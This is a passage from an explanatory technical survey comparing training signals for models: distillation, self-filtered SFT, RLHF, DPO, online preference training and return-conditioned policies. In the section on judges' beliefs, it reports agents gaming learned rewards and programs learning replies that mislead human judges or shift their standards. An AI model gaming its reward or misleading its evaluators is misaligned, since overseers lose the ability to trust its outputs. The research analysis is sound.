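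**On-policy distillation** applies a similar idea to language models. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. Han and colleagues express this as a policy gradient in which a token's advantage is ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).

Suppose the teacher gives reply B a probability of 0.9. If the student samples B, the advantage is ln(0.9/0.2), about 1.50, and z rises by 1.20. If it samples A, the advantage is ln(0.1/0.8), about −2.08, and z rises by 0.42. The average update is 0.57. Once the student also gives B a probability of 0.9, both advantages are zero and learning stops, whereas a reward of 1 for B would keep raising z.

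This version is less clearly instructive than it appears in the table, because the only thing the update takes from the teacher is the probability it gives to the token the student wrote. Other versions compare the two models' whole distributions at each token, so the student also learns which tokens the teacher makes more likely. In the two-reply case, the average update is 0.57 with either method.

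On-policy distillation is useful where ordinary rewards fail. If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, the best-known group-relative method) has no differences in reward to learn from, but a teacher can still give feedback on each token. Han and colleagues first used distillation alone, with about 57,000 difficult maths problems. It worked best when they restricted it to the 3.63% of problems where the student failed all eight attempts and the teacher succeeded in all eight. However, the teacher's ability limits how much the student can improve through distillation. The smallest student in the study solved 72.66% of MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, before training, 84.32% after distillation on all the data and 88.64% after GRPO.

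Some methods don't fit neatly in any cell. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train a model only on expert answers, but first let it attempt each question twice. The weight on the expert's answer is one minus the model's success rate, so grades of the model's own attempts determine how much it learns from that answer. For the two-reply program, the average weight is 0.8, and the average step falls from 0.8 to 0.64. On MATH-500, this method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 56.4% to 57.4%, whereas ordinary SFT lowered it to 52.2% and GRPO raised it to 59.4%.

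### Training on one's own filtered answers

A developer can also have the model write several answers, discard the wrong ones and run SFT on the rest. The training code is ordinary supervised code, and every example in the final dataset is an answer to imitate. But the filter acts as a reward of 1 for each answer it keeps and 0 for each answer it discards.

The two-reply program, for example, samples B a fifth of the time. The filter keeps only the Bs, and each one moves z by 0.8, so the average change per sampled reply is 0.16, exactly the same as with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A. If a faulty filter kept the As instead, this supposedly supervised method would train the program to give the wrong reply, just as a faulty reward would.

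The match is exact only if the developer samples afresh after each update and averages over all attempts, including those the filter rejects. In practice, developers often collect a batch, filter it and train on it for many steps, so the data become slightly out of date as the model changes. Keeping one correct answer per question also gives harder questions more weight. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time would then produce a step of 0.8 instead of 0.16, while one that it gets right 90% of the time would produce a step of 0.1 instead of 0.09.

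In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested such a loop on school-level word problems, using Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions per training problem, software removed those with wrong final answers, and the model trained on 2,000 of the remaining solutions. Its accuracy on 500 test questions rose from 41.9% to 52.5% after one round and 57.6% after four. No human or stronger model wrote any of the solutions, though the filter relied on known answers.

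They also compared solutions from three sources, using 2,000 examples from each. The model reached 52.5% after training on its own solutions, 54.0% after training on a larger model's, and 45.5% after training on human-written ones. The gap between the two models' solutions is too small to mean much with 500 questions. The seven-point gap between the model's own solutions and the human ones is more interesting, but the test required an exact match in both formatting and number, and the model's own filtered solutions may have been better practice for that.

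### Rewarding next-token guesses

Language models get most of their initial training by predicting the next token in existing text, with cross-entropy as the loss. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) turns the same text into a reinforcement learning task. Given the start of a passage, the model generates reasoning and then predicts the next token. A prediction that matches the actual token gets a positive reward, and any other gets zero.

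Here the model actually receives the exact-match reward from Wu and colleagues' identity, without the 1/π weight. The software has the right token but uses it only to grade the model's guess. The model also writes reasoning, for which the text contains no target, and the reward reinforces reasoning that leads to correct guesses. If only the guess mattered, using the token just for grading would be wasteful. The method belongs with ordinary reinforcement learning in the table because the model learns from its own outputs and the feedback is evaluative.

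A wrong guess still doesn't change the passage, so the model receives the author's real words at the next position. This is therefore reinforcement learning in a setting that, like a labelled dataset, doesn't respond to the model's output. *RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning before prediction during this stage of training, with a dense reward that doesn't require a verifier.

### Generalisation and forgetting

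The best-known evidence that the choice matters in practice comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to use the values of four cards to write an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and was then tested with "left" and "right". The prompt included the new rule each time.

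Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of compute. The table shows success rates for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation, all under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
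| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern held when the pictures changed instead of the rules. For instance, training on black suits with reinforcement learning raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

These results don't isolate reward as the cause. The reinforcement learner tried each problem several times and received a verifier's comments between attempts. With only one verification step, its gain on the text card game under the changed rule shrank to 0.48 points. The model also went through SFT before reinforcement learning. Without SFT, the base model's answers rambled so much that reinforcement learning failed, and after too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the changed rule.

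The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model no longer follows the new instruction, not that it has forgotten how to navigate. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. It replicated Chu and colleagues' set-up with the card game and a box-pushing puzzle, and found that models followed changed instructions well early in SFT but then rapidly lost the ability. It proposes that this happened because every training example used the same prompt, so the model could learn to ignore it. When the examples had varied prompts and included worked reasoning, SFT matched or surpassed the reinforcement learning baselines.

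*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the SFT objective itself is at fault, because Chu and colleagues saw the same pattern when the example answers contained errors. But flawed answers can all share one prompt too, so that doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It proves, for a simplified model with K possible solution methods, that reinforcement learning generalises to any mixture of them, while SFT generalises to mixtures of methods that each made up at least 1/log K of the relevant training answers. On this account, SFT falls short largely because its examples don't adequately cover some methods.

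The evidence on forgetting is cleaner, because Shenfeld and colleagues separated several of the possible causes. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran reinforcement learning using GRPO, with a reward for success and no penalty for moving away from the original model. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost intact, while SFT damaged them.

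To find out why, they compared four methods on the science task:

- GRPO, which trains on the model's own answers, good and bad.
- Training on the model's own correct answers only, the filtered method described above.
- SFT on correct answers from elsewhere.
- SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation, which contrasted correct and incorrect answers from elsewhere.

The filtered method behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The results depended on who produced the answers, and showing the model bad answers made little difference.

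Shenfeld and colleagues explain this through KL divergence. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.1, and both B and C are correct. Keeping only the model's correct answers gives a target of 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, which preserves their original ratio. The divergence of this target from the original model is ln 2, about 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If a teacher always writes C, the target is also always correct, but its divergence is ln 10, about 2.30. SFT trains the model toward whichever target its labels define, however far that is from the original model.

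Across their language-model runs, a curve based on divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, the figure was 96%. There they could also compute the perfectly accurate set of labels closest to the original model's outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's results. So a supervised loss can also limit forgetting, given the right data. They leave open whether the relation holds for much larger models, and they don't explain in detail why divergence on a new task should harm performance on old ones.

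*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) later applied the same point without reinforcement learning. It trained models on a series of tasks, mixing in some of their own earlier outputs as ordinary SFT examples. In the hardest case, plain SFT lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's scores on the earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. With a 10% replay budget, the drop was 0.65 points. At 1%, it was 2.29 points, 46% less than with conventional replay of stored training examples.

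## Preference labels and the reward inferred from them

A preference label such as "B over A" records which of two replies a judge preferred. It includes neither the right answer needed for SFT nor the grade needed for REINFORCE. To train a program on such labels, developers must first make an assumption about how a judge's choices relate to the quality of the replies.

### From comparisons to scores

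The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge picks B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_B − r_A)))

This is the logistic function again, with the gap in place of z. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being picked. If 70% of judges pick B, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The Elo system in chess similarly estimates who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

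Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the judges' choices exactly as well as 100.85 and 100, so a score means nothing by itself. This isn't a problem in the two-reply program, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged.

Under this model, agreement among judges also counts as a large difference in quality. If B is only slightly better than A but every judge notices and picks it, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, in which one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that such cycles often arise when developers pool the choices of people with different views.

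### Two stages: labels, then scores as reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this model to train agents to play Atari games or control simulated robots without access to a reward function. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network gave a score to each moment of a clip and was trained, with a cross-entropy loss, to predict people's choices from the clips' total scores. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to earn high scores from this network.

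The agents nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on the simulated robot tasks after 700 human comparisons. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. One agent never got past the first level of Qbert. Another did better at the driving game Enduro than an agent trained on the game's own score, because the judges gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

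Three things in this procedure can get called "reward", but only the third is one. The *label* is a training target for the reward model and never reaches the policy. A *score* is the reward model's output for any clip or reply, including text written by a person. A score becomes a *reward* when the training software applies it to something the policy has just done. The feedback is therefore instructive for the reward model, which learns which option the judge chose, and evaluative for the policy. If the reward model's gap between B and A is 0.85, the average REINFORCE update for the two-reply program is 0.85 × 0.16, or about 0.14.

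For language models, this approach is known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. Judges then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers train a reward model on their choices, often starting from a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

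expected score − β × KL(policy‖reference)

The reference is normally the fine-tuned model from the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, developers subtract β × ln(policy's probability / reference's probability) from each answer's score and use the result as the reward. So part of the reward in RLHF comes from the policy's own probabilities rather than from judges' preferences.

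### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the labels can train the policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They derived their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), from the policy that would maximise the same penalised objective.

The two-reply program has an exact answer. Raising p increases the expected score at a rate of r_B − r_A. It also increases the penalty, at a rate of β times the difference between the program's log-odds of B and the reference's. The log-odds of B are just z, so the two rates balance at

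z = z_ref + (r_B − r_A)/β

With a gap of 0.85 and β = 0.1, the best z is about 8.5 above the reference, which raises p from 0.2 to 0.999. With β = 1, the best p is only 0.37.

For any number of replies, the same reasoning gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy's probability for each reply is the reference's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible reply, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

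The next step is to take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between the scores of two replies to the same question. Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels. The probability of a judge's choice then depends only on the policy and the reference, and the policy can be trained to predict the labels. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, with σ for the logistic function, the loss is

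−ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

In the two-reply program, the expression inside the brackets is β(z − z_ref). Suppose the label is "B over A", β is 0.1 and the reference is the current program. The expression is then 0, and σ(0) is 0.5. A gradient step with α = 1 raises z by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which raises p from 0.200 to about 0.208.

The step would be 0.05 even for a program that gives B once in a thousand replies, because DPO doesn't require the program to produce any replies. In this respect DPO is like supervised learning from someone else's answers, except that each example also contains a reply to move away from. The steps shrink as z rises, because the loss gives less weight to pairs that the program already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

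In their own tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) for sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes much of DPO's influence to its low cost and simplicity, which let many more people experiment with this stage of training.

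### Is the implicit reward a reward?

Rafailov and colleagues call β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] the *implicit reward* in their paper, which is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". They prove that, under mild assumptions, this expression can represent any set of Bradley–Terry scores, up to a constant for each question.

But the implicit reward is calculated from the policy and the reference, not given to the program for something it did. Before training, when the policy and the reference are identical, it is zero for every reply. After the first step in the example, it is about 0.004 for B and −0.001 for A, because the step changed the program's probabilities. The implicit reward therefore results from the change in the policy, whereas in REINFORCE the reward comes first and causes the change. Someone could still use the implicit reward to train another program, by scoring that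 program's replies with the trained model and its reference and training it on the scores.

The implicit reward can also give a misleading picture of the policy. After that first step, B has a higher implicit reward than A, so the program ranks the pair correctly, yet it still answers A 79% of the time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) objects that DPO improves the preferred reply's standing relative to the reference without necessarily making the policy prefer that reply. RLHF can also end with a policy that favours the worse reply, as the two-reply program does with β = 1. The paper argues that RLHF developers can trace this to a strong penalty or an inaccurate reward model, and adjust either one. In the two-reply case, though, both methods have the same optimum, so this objection matters most when training stops early.

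### When the two routes lead to the same policy

If 70% of the labels are "B over A" and 30% are "A over B", DPO stops when σ(β(z − z_ref)) is 0.7. With β = 0.1, z is then about 8.5 above z_ref, the same value the two-stage method reaches.

Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this result. RLHF and DPO share an optimum if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring functions, the optimisation is exact, and the network can represent the best policies. The result doesn't depend on how many labels there are or which replies they cover.

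These conditions are hard to meet because a real network has a limited number of parameters, and changing one affects many answers at once. The policy may therefore be unable to fit all the comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three replies in which DPO ends with a lower expected reward than the policy it started from, even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have raised the expected reward. DPO's result depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and it is correct if one particular pair is much more common than the others.

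DPO also places little restriction on replies that nobody compared. Suppose a reference policy gives reply A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.1, and the only label is "B over A". One new policy gives A 0.35, B 0.55 and C 0.10. Another gives A 0.05, B 0.08 and C 0.87. Both roughly double the ratio of B to A, so they have almost the same DPO loss, although the second usually gives C, which no judge has seen. In RLHF, the KL penalty covers all three replies. The divergence from the reference is about 0.05 for the first policy and 1.64 for the second, so the second is worth choosing only if the reward model gives C a high score. RLHF can therefore still go wrong here if the reward model scores C too highly.

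### Online and offline training compared

*Offline* preference training uses a fixed set of compared replies. In *online* training, the model being trained produces new replies, and a judge or a reward model ranks them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests how much this difference matters by keeping the loss the same and changing only where the replies come from. The loss is IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios.

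Tang and colleagues compared offline and online training of 770-million-parameter policies on four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled the data and judged the final results in place of humans. The offline policies learned directly from the relabelled data, while the online ones learned from their own replies, ranked by a preference model trained on the same data. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The gaps were larger for summarisation and helpfulness. The team tried many settings for the offline method but only one for the online method, so the comparison probably doesn't favour online training.

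The online policies might have done better just because they saw more varied replies. To check this, Tang and colleagues saved all the replies from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. This brought little improvement except on the chat data. Using replies from a finished, high-performing online policy barely helped either. Including replies from the model about to be trained did help.

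They also found that offline policies learned to identify the preferred reply in the original pairs 60–70% of the time, while online policies scored below 50% but wrote better replies. Offline training also made the preferred replies in the dataset less likely than before, and the rejected ones even less likely. DPO-style losses allow this, as in the example where most of the probability goes to C.

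The online advantage is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same labels, so sampling more replies and scoring them with that model can't add any information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues investigated this using Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and a dataset of forum post summaries. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. Offline training used the same DPO settings on the original human comparisons.

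GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. Online DPO's win rate was 10–12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with less preference data. The 25 summaries were sampled only once, before training, so the advantage doesn't require constant resampling as the policy changes. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that replies from the starting model help.

Swamy and colleagues think the advantage arises because judging responses is often easier to learn than writing them. Similarly, it is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to find the right turn at every junction. On this account, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from limited data and online training then searches only among policies that do well by that rule, whereas DPO has to learn the harder skill directly from the labels.

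They tested this on tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, the advantage of online training fell to around one percentage point. It disappeared when they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. To compute ROUGE-L without seeing the reference, a reward model would have to encode the reference's text, and it could then write that text out.

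Both results support their explanation, but two-word summaries also leave less room for the samples to vary, which could itself shrink the gap. GPT-4o also wrote, ranked and judged these summaries. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the alternatives, such as better control of the KL penalty or easier optimisation.

More recent work supports this. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently outperforms offline DPO, and that separate preference models classify newly generated replies more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that DPO can perform much worse when the policy's replies differ from those in the preference data, and suggests using it online.

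### Fresh labels on the program's own replies

In online AI feedback, a form of online DPO, the model being trained writes two replies to a question and another language model picks the better one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this method, which keeps the DPO loss. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that such losses were designed for offline data and never properly adapted to online use, and proposes having the AI judge give numerical rewards instead.

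The new source of replies makes a large difference even though the loss is unchanged. The two-reply program can learn only from pairs that contain one A and one B. With p = 0.2, this is true of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. Each such pair raises z by 0.05, so the average step is 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.016, which is exactly β times the average REINFORCE update of 0.16. The table compares the average first step for a program that sometimes gives B with that for a program that almost never does.

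| Training signal | p = 0.2 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the answer B | 0.8 | 0.999 |
| REINFORCE, reward 1 for B and 0 for A | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Offline DPO, label "B over A" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Online DPO, judge always prefers B | 0.016 | 0.0001 |

The step sizes in different rows depend on β and the learning rate, so the useful comparison is within each row. Offline DPO takes the same step in both cases. Online DPO, like REINFORCE, almost stops learning when the program rarely produces B. It uses labels instead of numerical rewards, but the feedback still depends on what the program produces, so the program has to explore.

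### What judges believe, and what a learner can influence

People often choose something because of what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which might keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

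In the earlier example of the vague question, asking the user what they meant had a reward of 0 but a value of 0.81, because it usually led to a correct answer. A sensible judge who sees only the next step will therefore prefer asking to guessing. The standard method attributes this preference to the step's own reward, so the reward model learns to reward asking. If it gives 0.81 for each clarifying question, a program that asks ten in a row collects 8.1 without answering anything.

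Marklund and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, the learned reward equals the value of each situation plus a constant. In this case, judges compare single steps from the same situation, their choices reflect both immediate reward and expected future reward, the comparisons link all the situations, and there are unlimited labels. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

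Even a small mixture can be harmful. In their main example, an agent waits in one state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, then returns to waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. The best policy earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the reward model mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1, the agent can earn 1 per step by staying there forever, while its true reward is −1 per step. They designed the example to be sensitive to this mistake, and it depends on the goal being hard to revisit and the intermediate state being easy to stay in.

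They see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. But this kind of reward can also help. Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better with a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic labels than with the true reward, perhaps because they were rewarded for behaviour that usually came before success.

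Judges can also be wrong about a reply. If they can't check an answer, they may go by its length or confident tone. A program trained on a fixed dataset of their labels can still learn to write long or confident replies, but its replies can't change the labels. When judges evaluate the program's own replies during training, it can learn new ways to win approval, including ones that mislead them. A frozen reward model has similar weaknesses, but the program can exploit only the errors already in that model.

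When judges continue labelling during training, the program's behaviour also affects the later reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that this could be useful, because an agent trained to play Pong using only labels from the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Judges who labelled its later behaviour could mark such play down. But if seeing many long replies leads judges to expect length, those replies will also raise the scores of later long ones. Christiano and colleagues' method is not designed to credit an action for changing the judges' standards, so an agent could have this influence without training having selected for it.

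## Return as an input: models told what score to reach

In reinforcement learning and preference training, a score or a comparison determines which outputs an update makes more likely. Return-conditioning instead makes the score part of the model's input. The model learns, through an ordinary supervised loss such as cross-entropy, to predict each recorded action from the situation and the return that followed. After training, the user enters the return they want as part of the input.

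### A label in training, a request at run time

Suppose a log contains 1,000 replies from the two-reply program at p = 0.2, of which 200 are Bs with a score of 1 and 800 are As with a score of 0. To use the scores as inputs, the program needs two parameters, z₁ for when the input includes "score 1" and z₀ for when it includes "score 0". Both start at −1.39.

With a learning rate of 1, the first recorded B raises z₁ by 0.8 and does not change z₀. The first recorded A lowers z₀ by 0.2, which makes A *more* likely whenever the input is "score 0". After enough training, the program nearly always outputs B when given "score 1" and A when given "score 0".

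The program learns to imitate both replies, each under its own label, whereas REINFORCE would not have made A more likely for earning 0. If the developer replaced 1 and 0 with "red" and "blue", every update would be the same, so the number itself does not reinforce either reply. The preference for B comes from the user who types "score 1". The size of the number matters only because a network may generalise from the returns in its data to similar ones.

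At run time the number is only a request. If the user requests a 1 and the program replies A, which scores 0, the program is not updated. If somebody adds that reply and its score to the log, it becomes another example of how to score 0.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to Decision Transformer

A critic predicts reward from a situation. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making reward an input instead, so that the model receives a command to obtain a certain amount of reward within a certain time and outputs actions. Any stretch of past behaviour is a training example for the command it happened to fulfil, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

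Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. In principle, the algorithm only needs to take all the recorded stretches that began in a given situation, lasted a given time and earned a given return, and count what share of them began with action a. Most combinations never occur in the records, so a neural network estimates the share instead. The method changes the agent's goal to following commands, which gets around Barto and Dietterich's objection to turning rewards into losses. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that learning to follow commands doesn't formally maximise expected return.

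Models told what return to reach can learn from bad data, because a mediocre run is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre return. Kumar, Peng and Levine built the method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) on this observation. The method worked better when its input was an action's advantage instead of the return, but it still performed well below the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

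*Decision Transformer* applied the idea to stored data with a network that reads the last few dozen steps. At each step, the network is given the return still to come. If the user requests a return of 10 and the first action earns 3, the next request is 7. Chen and colleagues reported an average score of 74.7 on nine datasets of simulated robot movement, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100. Conservative Q-learning, a strong temporal-difference method for stored data, averaged 63.9.

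In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also trained a model to imitate only the top 10% of the data, ranked by return, without giving it the return as an input. It averaged 56.7 over eight datasets, compared with 56.1 for Decision Transformer, so most of the benefit seemed to come from imitating the good runs when data were plentiful. The bad runs helped too when data were scarce, as on the Atari game Breakout. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, Decision Transformer reached 267.5, while imitating all the data gave 138.9 and imitating the top 10% gave 28.5.

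*RvS* (2021), short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", put these methods in a common framework that takes either a return or a goal as input. Its small, plain network matched Decision Transformer on most of the movement tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) infers that the return input matters more than the transformer.

The method now has a modest role as a simple way to use stored data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it as a way to learn from imperfect demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Decision Transformer as closer to imitation than to temporal-difference learning, and warns that the model is limited by what its dataset covers. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) compares it with a much simpler method, imitating the top-scoring runs. One convenience of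 return-conditioning over such imitation is that the request can contain a separate number for each of several objectives, which *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses in work on safety.

### Good and bad tags for language models

For text, the requested score can be as simple as a tag. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of their training documents. They put a "good" tag in front of segments that scored above a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. The model learned to predict the tagged text with the usual next-token loss. To generate text, they prompted it with the "good" tag. They also had to stop the model from writing tags of its own, according to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). They blocked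 both tags in the experiments on offensive language and personal information, and only the "bad" tag in those on Python code.

This approach, called *conditional training*, keeps the bad text in the data. Deleting that text would also remove other things the model could learn from it, such as facts, vocabulary and what an insult looks like. The tag lets the model learn from the text without producing similar text by default.

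Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and compared several objectives. Ordinary training gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training, which tags the training data by toxicity, reduced this to 0.0011. Tagging the data from the start worked as well as or better than ordinary training followed by fine-tuning with feedback. The same toxicity classifier set the tags and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the model learned to produce text that this classifier rates as low in toxicity, which is not quite the same as inoffensive text.

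### When the high score was luck

For example, the records might contain 500 uses each of two actions, one safe and one a gamble. The safe action always returns 1. The gamble returns 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, so its average return is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4.

| Recorded return | Safe actions | Gambles | What a model does when the user requests this return | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
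| 5 | 0 | 50 | Always gambles | −4 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | Always plays safe | 1 |
| −5 | 0 | 450 | Always gambles | −4 |

Every recorded return of 5 came from a gamble, so requesting 5 makes the model choose the gamble, and the average result is the same as if the user had requested −5. More data wouldn't help, because the model has learned the records correctly. It has learned which action was taken when the return was 5, which differs from the action with the best average return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that requesting a high return favours actions whose return distribution has a high upper tail over those with a high average.

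Requesting 1 solves the problem here, but the user would have to know that 1 is the best achievable average. Sometimes no request leads to the best average. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) give an example in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, which is easy to follow with numbers. Action X succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the records, and action Y succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Successful Xs and successful Ys are equally common, at 9% of the records each. A model told to succeed therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, although always picking X would succeed in 90%. The only other possible request, failure, gives an even worse result.

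They also prove when the method does work, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them. Take a task with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each. There are three conditions:

- From every starting situation, at least a share α of the recorded runs earned the requested return.
- At every step, the chance that an action has anything other than its usual result is at most ε.
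- The request falls by the amount of each reward as it arrives, as in *Decision Transformer*.

The shortfall then has a limit:

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Without randomness, ε is 0 and the model achieves the return the user requests. If the user requests the best possible return, the policy is optimal. But even a little randomness can greatly reduce the return. With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and 10% of the runs earning the requested return (α = 0.1), the shortfall could be as large as 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the runs earned that return, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. The bound is a worst case, but the paper shows that the shortfall is about that large in some problems.

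Text generation avoids part of this problem because nothing outside a language model responds while it writes an answer. Luck still affects the score when graders are inconsistent, or when a tool or a person responds partway through.

### Taking the luck out of the label

If luck makes the label misleading, one remedy is to label each run with the average return for that kind of behaviour. Schmidhuber suggested in 2019 that commands should refer to expected rewards in environments that involve chance, and noted that this brings back central parts of traditional reinforcement learning. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) developed a version for neural networks, called ESPER, in *You Can't Count on Luck*.

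They first prove that a model of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if the fact that a run reached it reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded. A return of 5 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble paid off. The gamble wins in every record with that return, so those records misrepresent its real odds.

ESPER first trains a network to sort the recorded runs into clusters. Training favours cluster assignments that help predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help a second network predict the environment's next state, so the clusters should reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was. ESPER then calculates the average return in each cluster. Finally, a policy learns to predict actions from the situation and that average. In the gamble example, the clusters would be "safe", with a label of 1, and "gamble", with a label of −4. The highest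 return a user could sensibly request would be 1, which would produce the safe action.

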